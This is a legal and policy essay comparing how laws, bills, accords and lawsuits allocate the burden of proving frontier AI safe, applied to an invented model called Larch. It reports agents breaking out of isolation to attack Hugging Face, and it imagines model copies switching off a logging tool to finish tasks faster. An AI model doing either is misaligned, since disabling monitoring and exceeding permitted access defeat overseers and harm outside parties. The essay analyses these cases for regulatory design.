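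New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also barred the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a comparable ban, SB 1047, in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

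Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit makes it harder for a company to misdescribe its safeguards, but it doesn't make the company prove that they are good enough unless the auditor may also judge the framework itself.

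### The European Union's duty to justify

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

These duties apply to models with the kind of capabilities that create systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply if the European Commission finds that its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated". As in *Telstra*, the company has to disprove a risk once somebody has established the trigger. The European trigger is much easier to establish because it is an amount of computing rather than a scientifically plausible threat, so nobody has to study an unreleased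 model to show that the duties apply. The consequence is also milder, because the company has to manage the risk but the Commission does not assume that the harm will happen.

A company can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice* that the Commission published in July 2025. Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the code's Safety and Security chapter sends a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer may release the model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

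That is close to a safety case, but the developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable and does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company outside the code must still demonstrate that it complies by other adequate means, and it has no agreed template for doing so.

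Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company broke its duties intentionally or negligently, and the company can challenge the finding in the EU's courts. So the developer must produce its justification first, but a model with a weak justification stays on the market until the Commission acts. A chemical company with a poor registration under REACH is in much the same position.

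### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal in the United States is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. It would replace the state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, argued in a statement published by Obernolte's office that uniform federal standards would be better than different standards in each state.

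Much of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, extends the Californian approach. It would require large developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. They would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

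The bill adds a test of safety for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by Commerce. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each.

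This standard may be lenient. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $200 billion, and it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had left out a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the risk. The British rule on reasonably practicable precautions would require that safeguard. The developer also has an incentive to estimate the benefits generously, and they are at least as hard to measure as the risks.

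A bad report from the verifier does not stop a model. The verifier recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to say what it has done or plans to do about them. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government, but not for leaving the risk too high. If the verifier finds that a shortfall creates an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

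The verifier bears a heavier burden than the developer in one respect. If a model it has verified turns out not to be acceptably safe, Commerce must revoke the verifier's licence unless the verifier demonstrates that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But people harmed by the model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

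Only the Secretary could stop a model, by suspending or restricting its development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. "Imminent" means the risk is present or impending, so on a natural reading the government would not have to show that the disaster itself is about to happen.

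The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. In federal rules on suspending government contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which courts have compared to probable cause for an arrest. If Commerce read the phrase the same way, the government would have the burden of proof, but the standard would be well below "more likely than not". The hearing is also a weak check on the order because the Secretary decides the outcome.

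A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and it can lapse sooner if the developer asks for a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A federal court in Washington, D.C. could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but could not decide the scientific questions afresh. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

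### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill said the government could block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

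These thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. Commerce would have to petition a federal court rather than issue an order itself, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C. would decide. According to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators.

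Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer's experts disagree, and the judge finds both sides equally persuasive. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would lose because it would bear the legal burden and would not have convinced the judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the judge would ask only whether the Secretary had acted rationally, and the order would probably stand on such evenly balanced evidence.

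The draft also tells the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but listing only the harms of an order encourages the judge to give them more weight.

Critics also objected that evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as it did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Another objection was that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides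 state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change with the technology.

The draft would bar other federal officials from suspending a model, and Hashim reports that it would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is today. He seems to be right about orders based on catastrophic risk, since the draft would replace the existing routes to them with a single narrow one. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

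An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" taken from a framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the framework is broader than the draft on one important point. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for officials to have the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A risk can be significant for years without being imminent. The framework also warns against overly broad regulatory power, and the draft reflects that warning more fully.

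After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. In the statements Hashim reports, he did not promise to change the burden of proof or the court's lack of deference.

There is a serious argument for the draft's approach. A government with the power to block models could use it to punish a company it dislikes, and a judge who examines the evidence independently protects well against that. Hashim thinks that Anthropic, which has been in conflict with the Trump administration, wrote the draft with this danger in mind. But the danger is a reason for the court to be independent of the government, not for it to give no weight to independent evaluators.

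### Promises without a burden of proof

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control in the accord. The developer monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

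This could produce useful evidence, but the developer never has to persuade anyone outside the company. If the auditor finds that the controls do not work, the board decides what to do. The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

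OpenAI had proposed a stricter check in June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, and CAISI would lose its chance to give a warning beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Under a licensing law, by contrast, the applicant has to wait if the regulator is slow.

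*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November, outlining legislation with five principles: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. Under this outline, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

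Unlike a burden of proof, the waiting period would delay every model above the threshold, with or without evidence of danger, and would end on a fixed date even if the developer had shown nothing. Its value would depend on what evaluators could learn in that time. The government would probably have to justify each use of the power to block training, as in the FRONTIER Act, unless the statute required developers to justify the training first.

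### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two lawsuits now test what people can prove against AI developers under existing law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

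The nonprofits have the burden of proof. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice, though the state's supreme court has held that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert resources to counter the practice. Plaintiffs must then show that the practice is more likely than not unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. In one of the several tests Californian courts use for "unfair", the judge weighs the harm to victims against the usefulness of the conduct, so the companies could cite the benefits of AI in their defence.

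The leaders' warnings are useful evidence, because a company cannot easily deny a danger that its own chief executive has described. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. But a warning about a technology is weak proof that one company is developing it unfairly. Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". To win, the nonprofits will probably have to show that the companies are not making those choices, and the companies hold much of the evidence. Anthropic's leaked draft might have blocked a suit like this one, since it would have stopped state courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

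California's own suit is narrower and looks easier to prove. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

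The state does not have to predict a catastrophe, because the break-in has already happened. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack, which is good evidence that the isolation failed. It does not settle whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. By calling the break-in a "warning shot", the company conceded that it was serious but not that it was predictable. Evidence of earlier warnings would help the state more. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. How much that helps depends on whether the warnings were about this kind of failure.

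Both suits are only a few weeks old, so no court has tested the evidence yet.

### Liability after harm in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people who have suffered harm to sue. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

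The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

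Another presumption could matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

A presumption that requires the claimant to show that a defect is "likely" helps claimants more in some countries than in others. In Ireland, a claimant normally has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little. German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, so the presumption could let a claimant win a case they would otherwise lose.

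Uncertainty about AI could help either side in a liability case. Suppose an AI model gives a user dangerous medical advice and the user is injured. Nobody can say exactly why the model gave that answer, but experts think a flaw in its training is the likely cause. A German court could presume the defect and the causal link, and the developer would then have to show another explanation. The developer could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence.

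Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to personal property or loss of personal data. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company would need another legal basis for its claim.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have covered some of these cases through claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a developer or user of an AI system had breached a duty of care, and that it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the system did, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Claims based on fault therefore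 still depend on each country's rules of proof.

### Where each burden falls

The table covers the laws, proposals and lawsuits above. "Civil standard" means more likely than not.

| Instrument | Who must show what | Standard | Who judges | If the proof falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | The developer justifies why systemic risks are acceptable | Criteria the developer sets, subject to the Act's duties | The developer first, then the European Commission | The model stays on the market unless the Commission restricts or recalls it; fines are possible |
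| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (enacted) | The developer discloses; the state proves a violation | Civil standard for a violation | The courts; auditors also check developers in Illinois from 2028 | The state cannot collect a penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | The largest developers show that risk is acceptably low | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risks | A licensed verifier | The verifier recommends corrections, and refers imminent risks to the Secretary of Commerce |
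| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (proposed) | The Secretary shows an imminent catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing | The Secretary, with limited court review | The order lapses, or a court sets it aside |
| Anthropic's draft bill (circulated) | Commerce proves a foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm thresholds | Probably the civil standard, without deference | A federal court | The developer may release the model or keep it in use |
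| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer shows that its controls work | None stated | Auditors and the company's board | The board oversees the repairs; no legal penalty |
| Amodei's principles (proposed) | The developer assesses its risks; the government would probably justify blocking training | Not settled | Evaluators and the government | Depends on the eventual statute |
| Nonprofits' suit (pending) | The nonprofits prove a loss and an unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practice | Civil standard | A Californian court | Development continues |
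| California's suit against OpenAI (pending) | The state proves that safeguards were inadequate and the attack foreseeable | Civil standard | The court hearing the case | OpenAI is not liable on that claim |
| EU Product Liability Directive (from 9 December 2026) | The claimant proves defect, damage and cause, with the help of presumptions the manufacturer can rebut | National standard, or "likely" in very complex cases | National courts | The claimant gets no compensation; if a presumption applies and the manufacturer cannot rebut it, the manufacturer pays |

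## Applying the tribunals' tests to a frontier AI model

Larch is an invented model made by Tarn, an invented American company. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations and cost $800 million. Tarn wants to offer Larch to the public on its own servers, behind filters. Inside the company, 2,000 copies of Larch have already spent three months writing code for the next model.

The evidence about Larch is mixed. In a trial of 80 novices, those with an unfiltered Larch got further with practice laboratory tasks than those with only a search engine, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Larch broke into 30 of 100 test networks, while the previous model broke into 12. Twice during internal work, a copy switched off a logging tool to finish a task sooner. Tarn's staff call this a harmless shortcut, but two outside researchers think it could be an early sign of something worse.

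Suppose Congress wants a licensing commission to deal with models like Larch and has to decide what Tarn must prove, when, and to whom.

### What should trigger the duty

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that use at least 10²⁶ operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework starts at 10²⁵ operations, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Larch is above both computing thresholds.

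But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a rival could match Larch a year later with 10²⁶ operations, and soon afterwards with too few for ARI's rule to apply. ARI therefore proposes that the regulator revise the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what is measurable.

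A measured capability is closer to the actual danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. But somebody has to run the tests first, and EPA got stuck at that step under the original chemicals law. Outsiders who had to meet the *Telstra* conditions would be worse off than EPA, since they could not examine Larch at all.

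An incident gives the firmest evidence but may come too late. Britain required offshore safety cases only after 167 men had died on Piper Alpha. An incident trigger also works only if someone reports the incident. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

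The triggers work best together. Computing power could trigger a duty to test and report, much as tonnage does under REACH. A worrying test result or an incident could then trigger the heavier duty to persuade the commission. Larch's record against the test networks would probably be enough to trigger that heavier duty. The novice trial is harder to classify, because Tarn could avoid a significant result by recruiting too few people. *Waddenzee* suggests applying the duty unless objective information rules out the danger.

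### Before training, internal use or release

Most environmental permits come before the first discharge, because a factory cannot pollute a river until it is built. Larch, however, could do harm before it has any customers, if someone steals a copy or if a copy used internally sabotages its successor's code. ARI therefore counts internal use as deployment.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting regulation earlier. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, might later have to submit a safety case before each run, and might eventually need approval. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also describe a system in which developers make a safety case before development begins.

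Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem with the Lake Erie reactor and let the company build first and prove most of its case later. Justice Douglas's warning about momentum would apply to Tarn once it had spent $800 million. But a half-trained model may already have dangerous abilities, whereas an unfinished reactor without fuel cannot melt down.

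The commission could require proof in stages. Before training, Tarn would have to show that it can contain whatever it produces, which depends on its security, its staff and its ability to stop the training run. Mark and Scher draw a similar lesson from nuclear licensing and suggest isolating models from networks and preventing their theft. Tarn would then have to prove its claims about Larch's behaviour before large-scale internal use and again before release.

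### Which burden moves, and on which claim

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the broadest case for shifting the burden of proof to developers. Like Judge Weeramantry in the *Nuclear Tests* case, they reason that whoever creates the danger holds most of the information. They would keep AI products off the market until the potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence, are "fully understood". They concede that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support, citing the ICJ's refusal to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills*. Congress could still enact the rule, but it would demand impossible proof, because Tarn could never show that it fully understood Larch.

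The *Telstra* rule is narrower, since Tarn would have to answer only plausible threats and could still win by showing that the model's benefits outweigh them. That could work for attacks on computer networks, but it works badly for an epidemic, because almost no benefit would outweigh an epidemic that the commission had to treat as certain. For the gravest harms, it makes more sense to require proof that the risk is below a set limit.

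A legislature could also leave the question to lawsuits after harm has occurred. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to govern frontier AI largely by itself while prior regulation stays "anemic". Hiller and Sewell, in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose helping claimants by having courts presume that certain AI systems are biased and opaque until the developer rebuts this. Their proposal shifts the duty to explain to the developer but doesn't require anyone to approve the system beforehand.

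*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that lawsuits let courts adapt to each case and that an industry may find many courts harder to influence than one agency. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose Tarn is worth $300 billion and its model Larch has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but Tarn's expected liability is at most $1.5 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to spend on safety. Victims may also never learn that AI was involved. Liability is therefore better suited to moderate harms, while harms that would bankrupt the developer call for proof of safety in advance.

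For Larch, the commission could require proof of three claims:

- The public version will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon.
- It will not materially increase serious cyberattacks.
- Tarn's staff can detect and stop an internal copy before it causes severe harm.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that precautionary frameworks do not suit general-purpose language models and recommends regulating specific applications instead. But the three claims concern ways Larch could do harm, not its uses, so testers can check whether the filters stop questions about weapons without first listing every use. Rules for applications would also miss the worst cases, because a terrorist would not seek approval for an application and Tarn's internal copies are not part of any product.

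The objection is right about many ordinary uses. Whether Larch gives safe medical advice depends on who asks and whether a doctor checks the answer, so rules for hospitals may work better than a licence for the model. The commission's list will also be incomplete. ARI proposes five categories of risk, and the regulator could add others but not remove any of the five.

### How strong the proof must be

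Under the error-cost formula, the highest acceptable chance of harm is *B*/(*B* + *H*). Refusing Larch would probably only delay it, so *B* is what people lose by waiting. Suppose a six-month delay would cost $10 billion. That figure and the losses below are invented.

| Harm | Net loss if it happens (*H*) | Ceiling if this were the only danger | Ceiling if all three share the limit equally |
|---|---|---|---|
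| A wave of cyberattacks | $40 billion | 20% | 6.7% |
| An engineered epidemic | $1 trillion | 1% | 0.33% |
| Loss of control over the model | $10 trillion | 0.1% | 0.033% |

The last column is necessary because one licence would expose people to all three dangers. If Larch were just below each separate ceiling, the expected loss would be about $28 billion, far more than the benefit. If we assume that at most one of the harms happens, permitting Larch costs less than delaying it only when

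*p*₁(*B* + *H*₁) + *p*₂(*B* + *H*₂) + *p*₃(*B* + *H*₃) < *B*

Dividing each separate ceiling by three keeps the total within this limit. A commission that tested each danger in isolation would approve models it should refuse.

The ceilings depend heavily on the values. If an epidemic would cost $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, its separate ceiling rises from 1% to 9%. Congress should set these values, or at least the ceilings, in advance, so that the commission does not choose them after seeing who has applied.

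The formula also needs a probability, and AI doesn't have a long record of harm from which to calculate one, as benzene does. Evidence about AI is growing. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had shown very real risks to cybersecurity, but he said only that biological risks "may soon follow". Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This evidence is enough to make the threat plausible under *Telstra*, but it does not help the commission estimate the risk from Larch.

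John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, concludes from this uncertainty that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits are certain and there is no consensus that the existential risk is real. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis relies on, makes an exception for catastrophes of unknown probability. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that cost-benefit analysis can itself sometimes favour precaution. McGinnis is right that a remote risk should count for less than a likely one, but a risk of unknown probability is not necessarily remote.

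*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) would reverse the burden of proof only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. Loss of control or an epidemic might qualify. A wave of cyberattacks probably would not, which is a reason to require only the ordinary civil standard of proof for the claim about cyberattacks.

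The commission could use one strict phrase for every harm, as in *Waddenzee*, but then a recoverable cyberattack would face the same test as an epidemic. It could also write the percentages into the licence, but Tarn could not prove by testing that it met them, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.033% would take about 9,000 independent trial releases without harm.

The third way is to use the percentages to set safety margins, as nuclear regulators do. For instance, the commission might require the filters to withstand 500 hours of attack by experts and the stored model to be secure against a well-funded criminal group. Tarn would then have to show that it more likely than not met each margin. This is the most workable design, but objectors at Oyster Creek complained that they could not get a hearing on whether the margin was large enough. To avoid the same flaw,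 the commission would have to let objectors challenge the size of the margins as well as whether Tarn met them.

AI has no numerical limit comparable to the exposure standard that made *Telstra* an easy case. ARI wants the regulator to base minimum standards on company practice, government analysis and independent research, and to update them regularly. The first standards would be partly guesswork, so early licences should be narrower than later ones.

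### Is a duty to prove safety a ban in practice?

Opponents argue that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so a duty to do so would in effect ban frontier AI. They are right if the rule requires full understanding or proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard that the Court rejected in *Addington*.

The argument is weaker against the three claims and their margins. Tarn could let only vetted security firms use Larch's hacking abilities and pay experts to attack the model's biological filters. Tarn would have the most trouble with the internal copies, because it cannot show why two of them switched off the logging tool. The commission could require a person to approve every change those copies make, which would slow Tarn's research without stopping the public release.

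The objection still holds for a model that is dangerous without safeguards, is too capable for any safeguard to contain, and might behave well only during tests. A developer could not meet the duty with current methods, so the duty would amount to a ban on such a model until the science improved. Supporters of the duty should admit this and argue that a ban would be justified in that case.

Even without a licensing law, Tarn might not be free to release Larch. ARI writes that the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases based on unspecified criteria. With a published standard, Tarn would at least know what it had to prove and could challenge a refusal that didn't follow the standard.

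American developers might also argue that a licence restricts free speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They expect courts to allow licensing if it has proper procedural safeguards, though Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise it. They worry more that agencies work too slowly to keep up with AI.

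### Who tests the evidence

Tarn could hire its own verifier, as under the FRONTIER Act, or government examiners could do the testing. The Nimrod disaster is a warning about the first option, because the independent adviser signed off a poor safety case without adequate scrutiny. Under ARI's plan, government examiners at first do all the work, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers join only once the government certifies that enough competent ones exist. In the final phase, the developer picks one verifier for each category of risk and the government assigns another.

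Under ARI's approach, private verifiers may check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but only the government may decide whether the framework is good enough. For Larch, a verifier could confirm that Tarn ran the promised novice trial, and the commission would decide whether 80 people were enough.

The examiners would need the unfiltered model, the records of the two logging incidents, and private access to the staff who investigated them. Tarn should also have to register each safety test before running it, as pesticide companies now do in Europe. Otherwise, it could run the novice trial five times and submit only the most reassuring result.

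Critics doubt that regulators have the expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. According to LawAI, a federal proposal called GAAIA would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. That is about $20 million per lab, whereas Tarn spent $800 million training Larch.

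The burden of proof makes up for some of this difference, because the commission only has to find the gaps in Tarn's case, not build its own. But it still needs people who can find them. The retired judge in *Nayudu*, who had no technical help, failed to find the gaps in that case. For Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that it might be best for the AI Security Institute to stay separate and advise a new regulator, because enforcement powers could make companies less willing to work with the institute.

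An expert commission could still be too slow. If it took nine months to review each model, Larch might be out of date before anyone could use it. Letting Tarn go ahead once a deadline passes, as OpenAI proposed, would reward it for submitting a confusing file. But if Tarn had to wait indefinitely, the regulator would have little reason to hurry. A compromise is to let Tarn continue at the stage it has already reached but not move to the next one.

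### Staged release under the New Zealand requirements

Suppose Tarn proposes to give Larch to 10,000 vetted researchers, then to a million customers, then to everyone, and finally to publish the weights so that anyone could run a copy. *MAIAM* similarly proposes different levels of access for different users. Under the test from the salmon case, Tarn would first have to give reasonable assurance that the plan would work. In that case, the Supreme Court of New Zealand cited an earlier decision, which held that applicants need not research every hypothesis first but must make enough of a case to begin.

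Tarn could supply only part of the baseline information. It could count suspicious requests to its older models, but it would struggle to learn how many attacks succeed elsewhere or which company's AI the attackers used. In the Marlborough Sounds, by contrast, scientists could measure nutrients before the farms opened.

Monitoring the first stage would reveal less about the next stage for Larch than for a salmon farm. Three thousand tonnes of salmon feed affect the water in much the same way as 6,000 tonnes, so the council can learn something about the next stage from the first. Larch's first users, however, would be vetted experts rather than a random sample of the public. If one person in 100,000 would try to make a weapon with Larch, a random group of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of including no such person, and vetting makes one even less likely. A first stage without incidents would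 therefore show that Larch works safely for well-meaning experts, but it would hardly test the filters against attackers, so Tarn would have to hire people to attack them.

The limits that trigger action would have to be very low. Suppose someone posts a way around the filters and the number of people using it doubles every day. If Tarn takes four days to notice and fix the problem, that number grows sixteenfold, so the alarm has to go off at one-sixteenth of the tolerable level. That may be possible for minor cyberattacks. If even one successful attack is intolerable, as with a biological weapon, an alarm triggered by successful attacks will always go off too late.

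The stages differ most clearly in how reversible they are. While Larch runs on Tarn's servers, the company can switch it off, though it cannot take back instructions Larch has already given someone. Once Tarn publishes the weights, people can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Under the New Zealand court's reasoning about endangered species, Tarn would have to prove before publishing the weights that Larch could not cause catastrophic harm even without safeguards. It could not publish them to find out whether doing so was safe.

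Larch's cyber abilities could therefore meet the New Zealand requirements if the model ran on Tarn's servers with good monitoring. Its biological abilities could meet them only if Tarn had shown, before the first stage, that the filters work reliably or that the unfiltered model gives novices little help.

The commission could also borrow some of the salmon farms' conditions. The approved farms were permanently limited to less than half the feed the company had asked for. Their consents would lapse after three years if the council had not approved a plan for collecting baseline data. Under a similar condition, Tarn would lose its licence if it kept postponing the promised tests.

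### Disputes and renewal

Four months after the first stage begins, an examiner reports a way around Larch's cyber filters and Tarn disputes the finding. The commission could shut Larch down, freeze the release at 10,000 users or let the expansion continue until someone proves harm. ARI would halt "further development or deployment" while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. If that only prevents expansion, it resembles the rule for the Waitata salmon farm. If it means shutting down the existing service, any plausible complaint could trigger a shutdown, which was Judge Wolfrum's worry in the MOX case.

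An urgent danger needs a faster remedy, such as the emergency order in ARI's plan, which would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would uphold the order only on "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. The government would have to justify interrupting a lawful service, but it could stop the service before preparing its full case.

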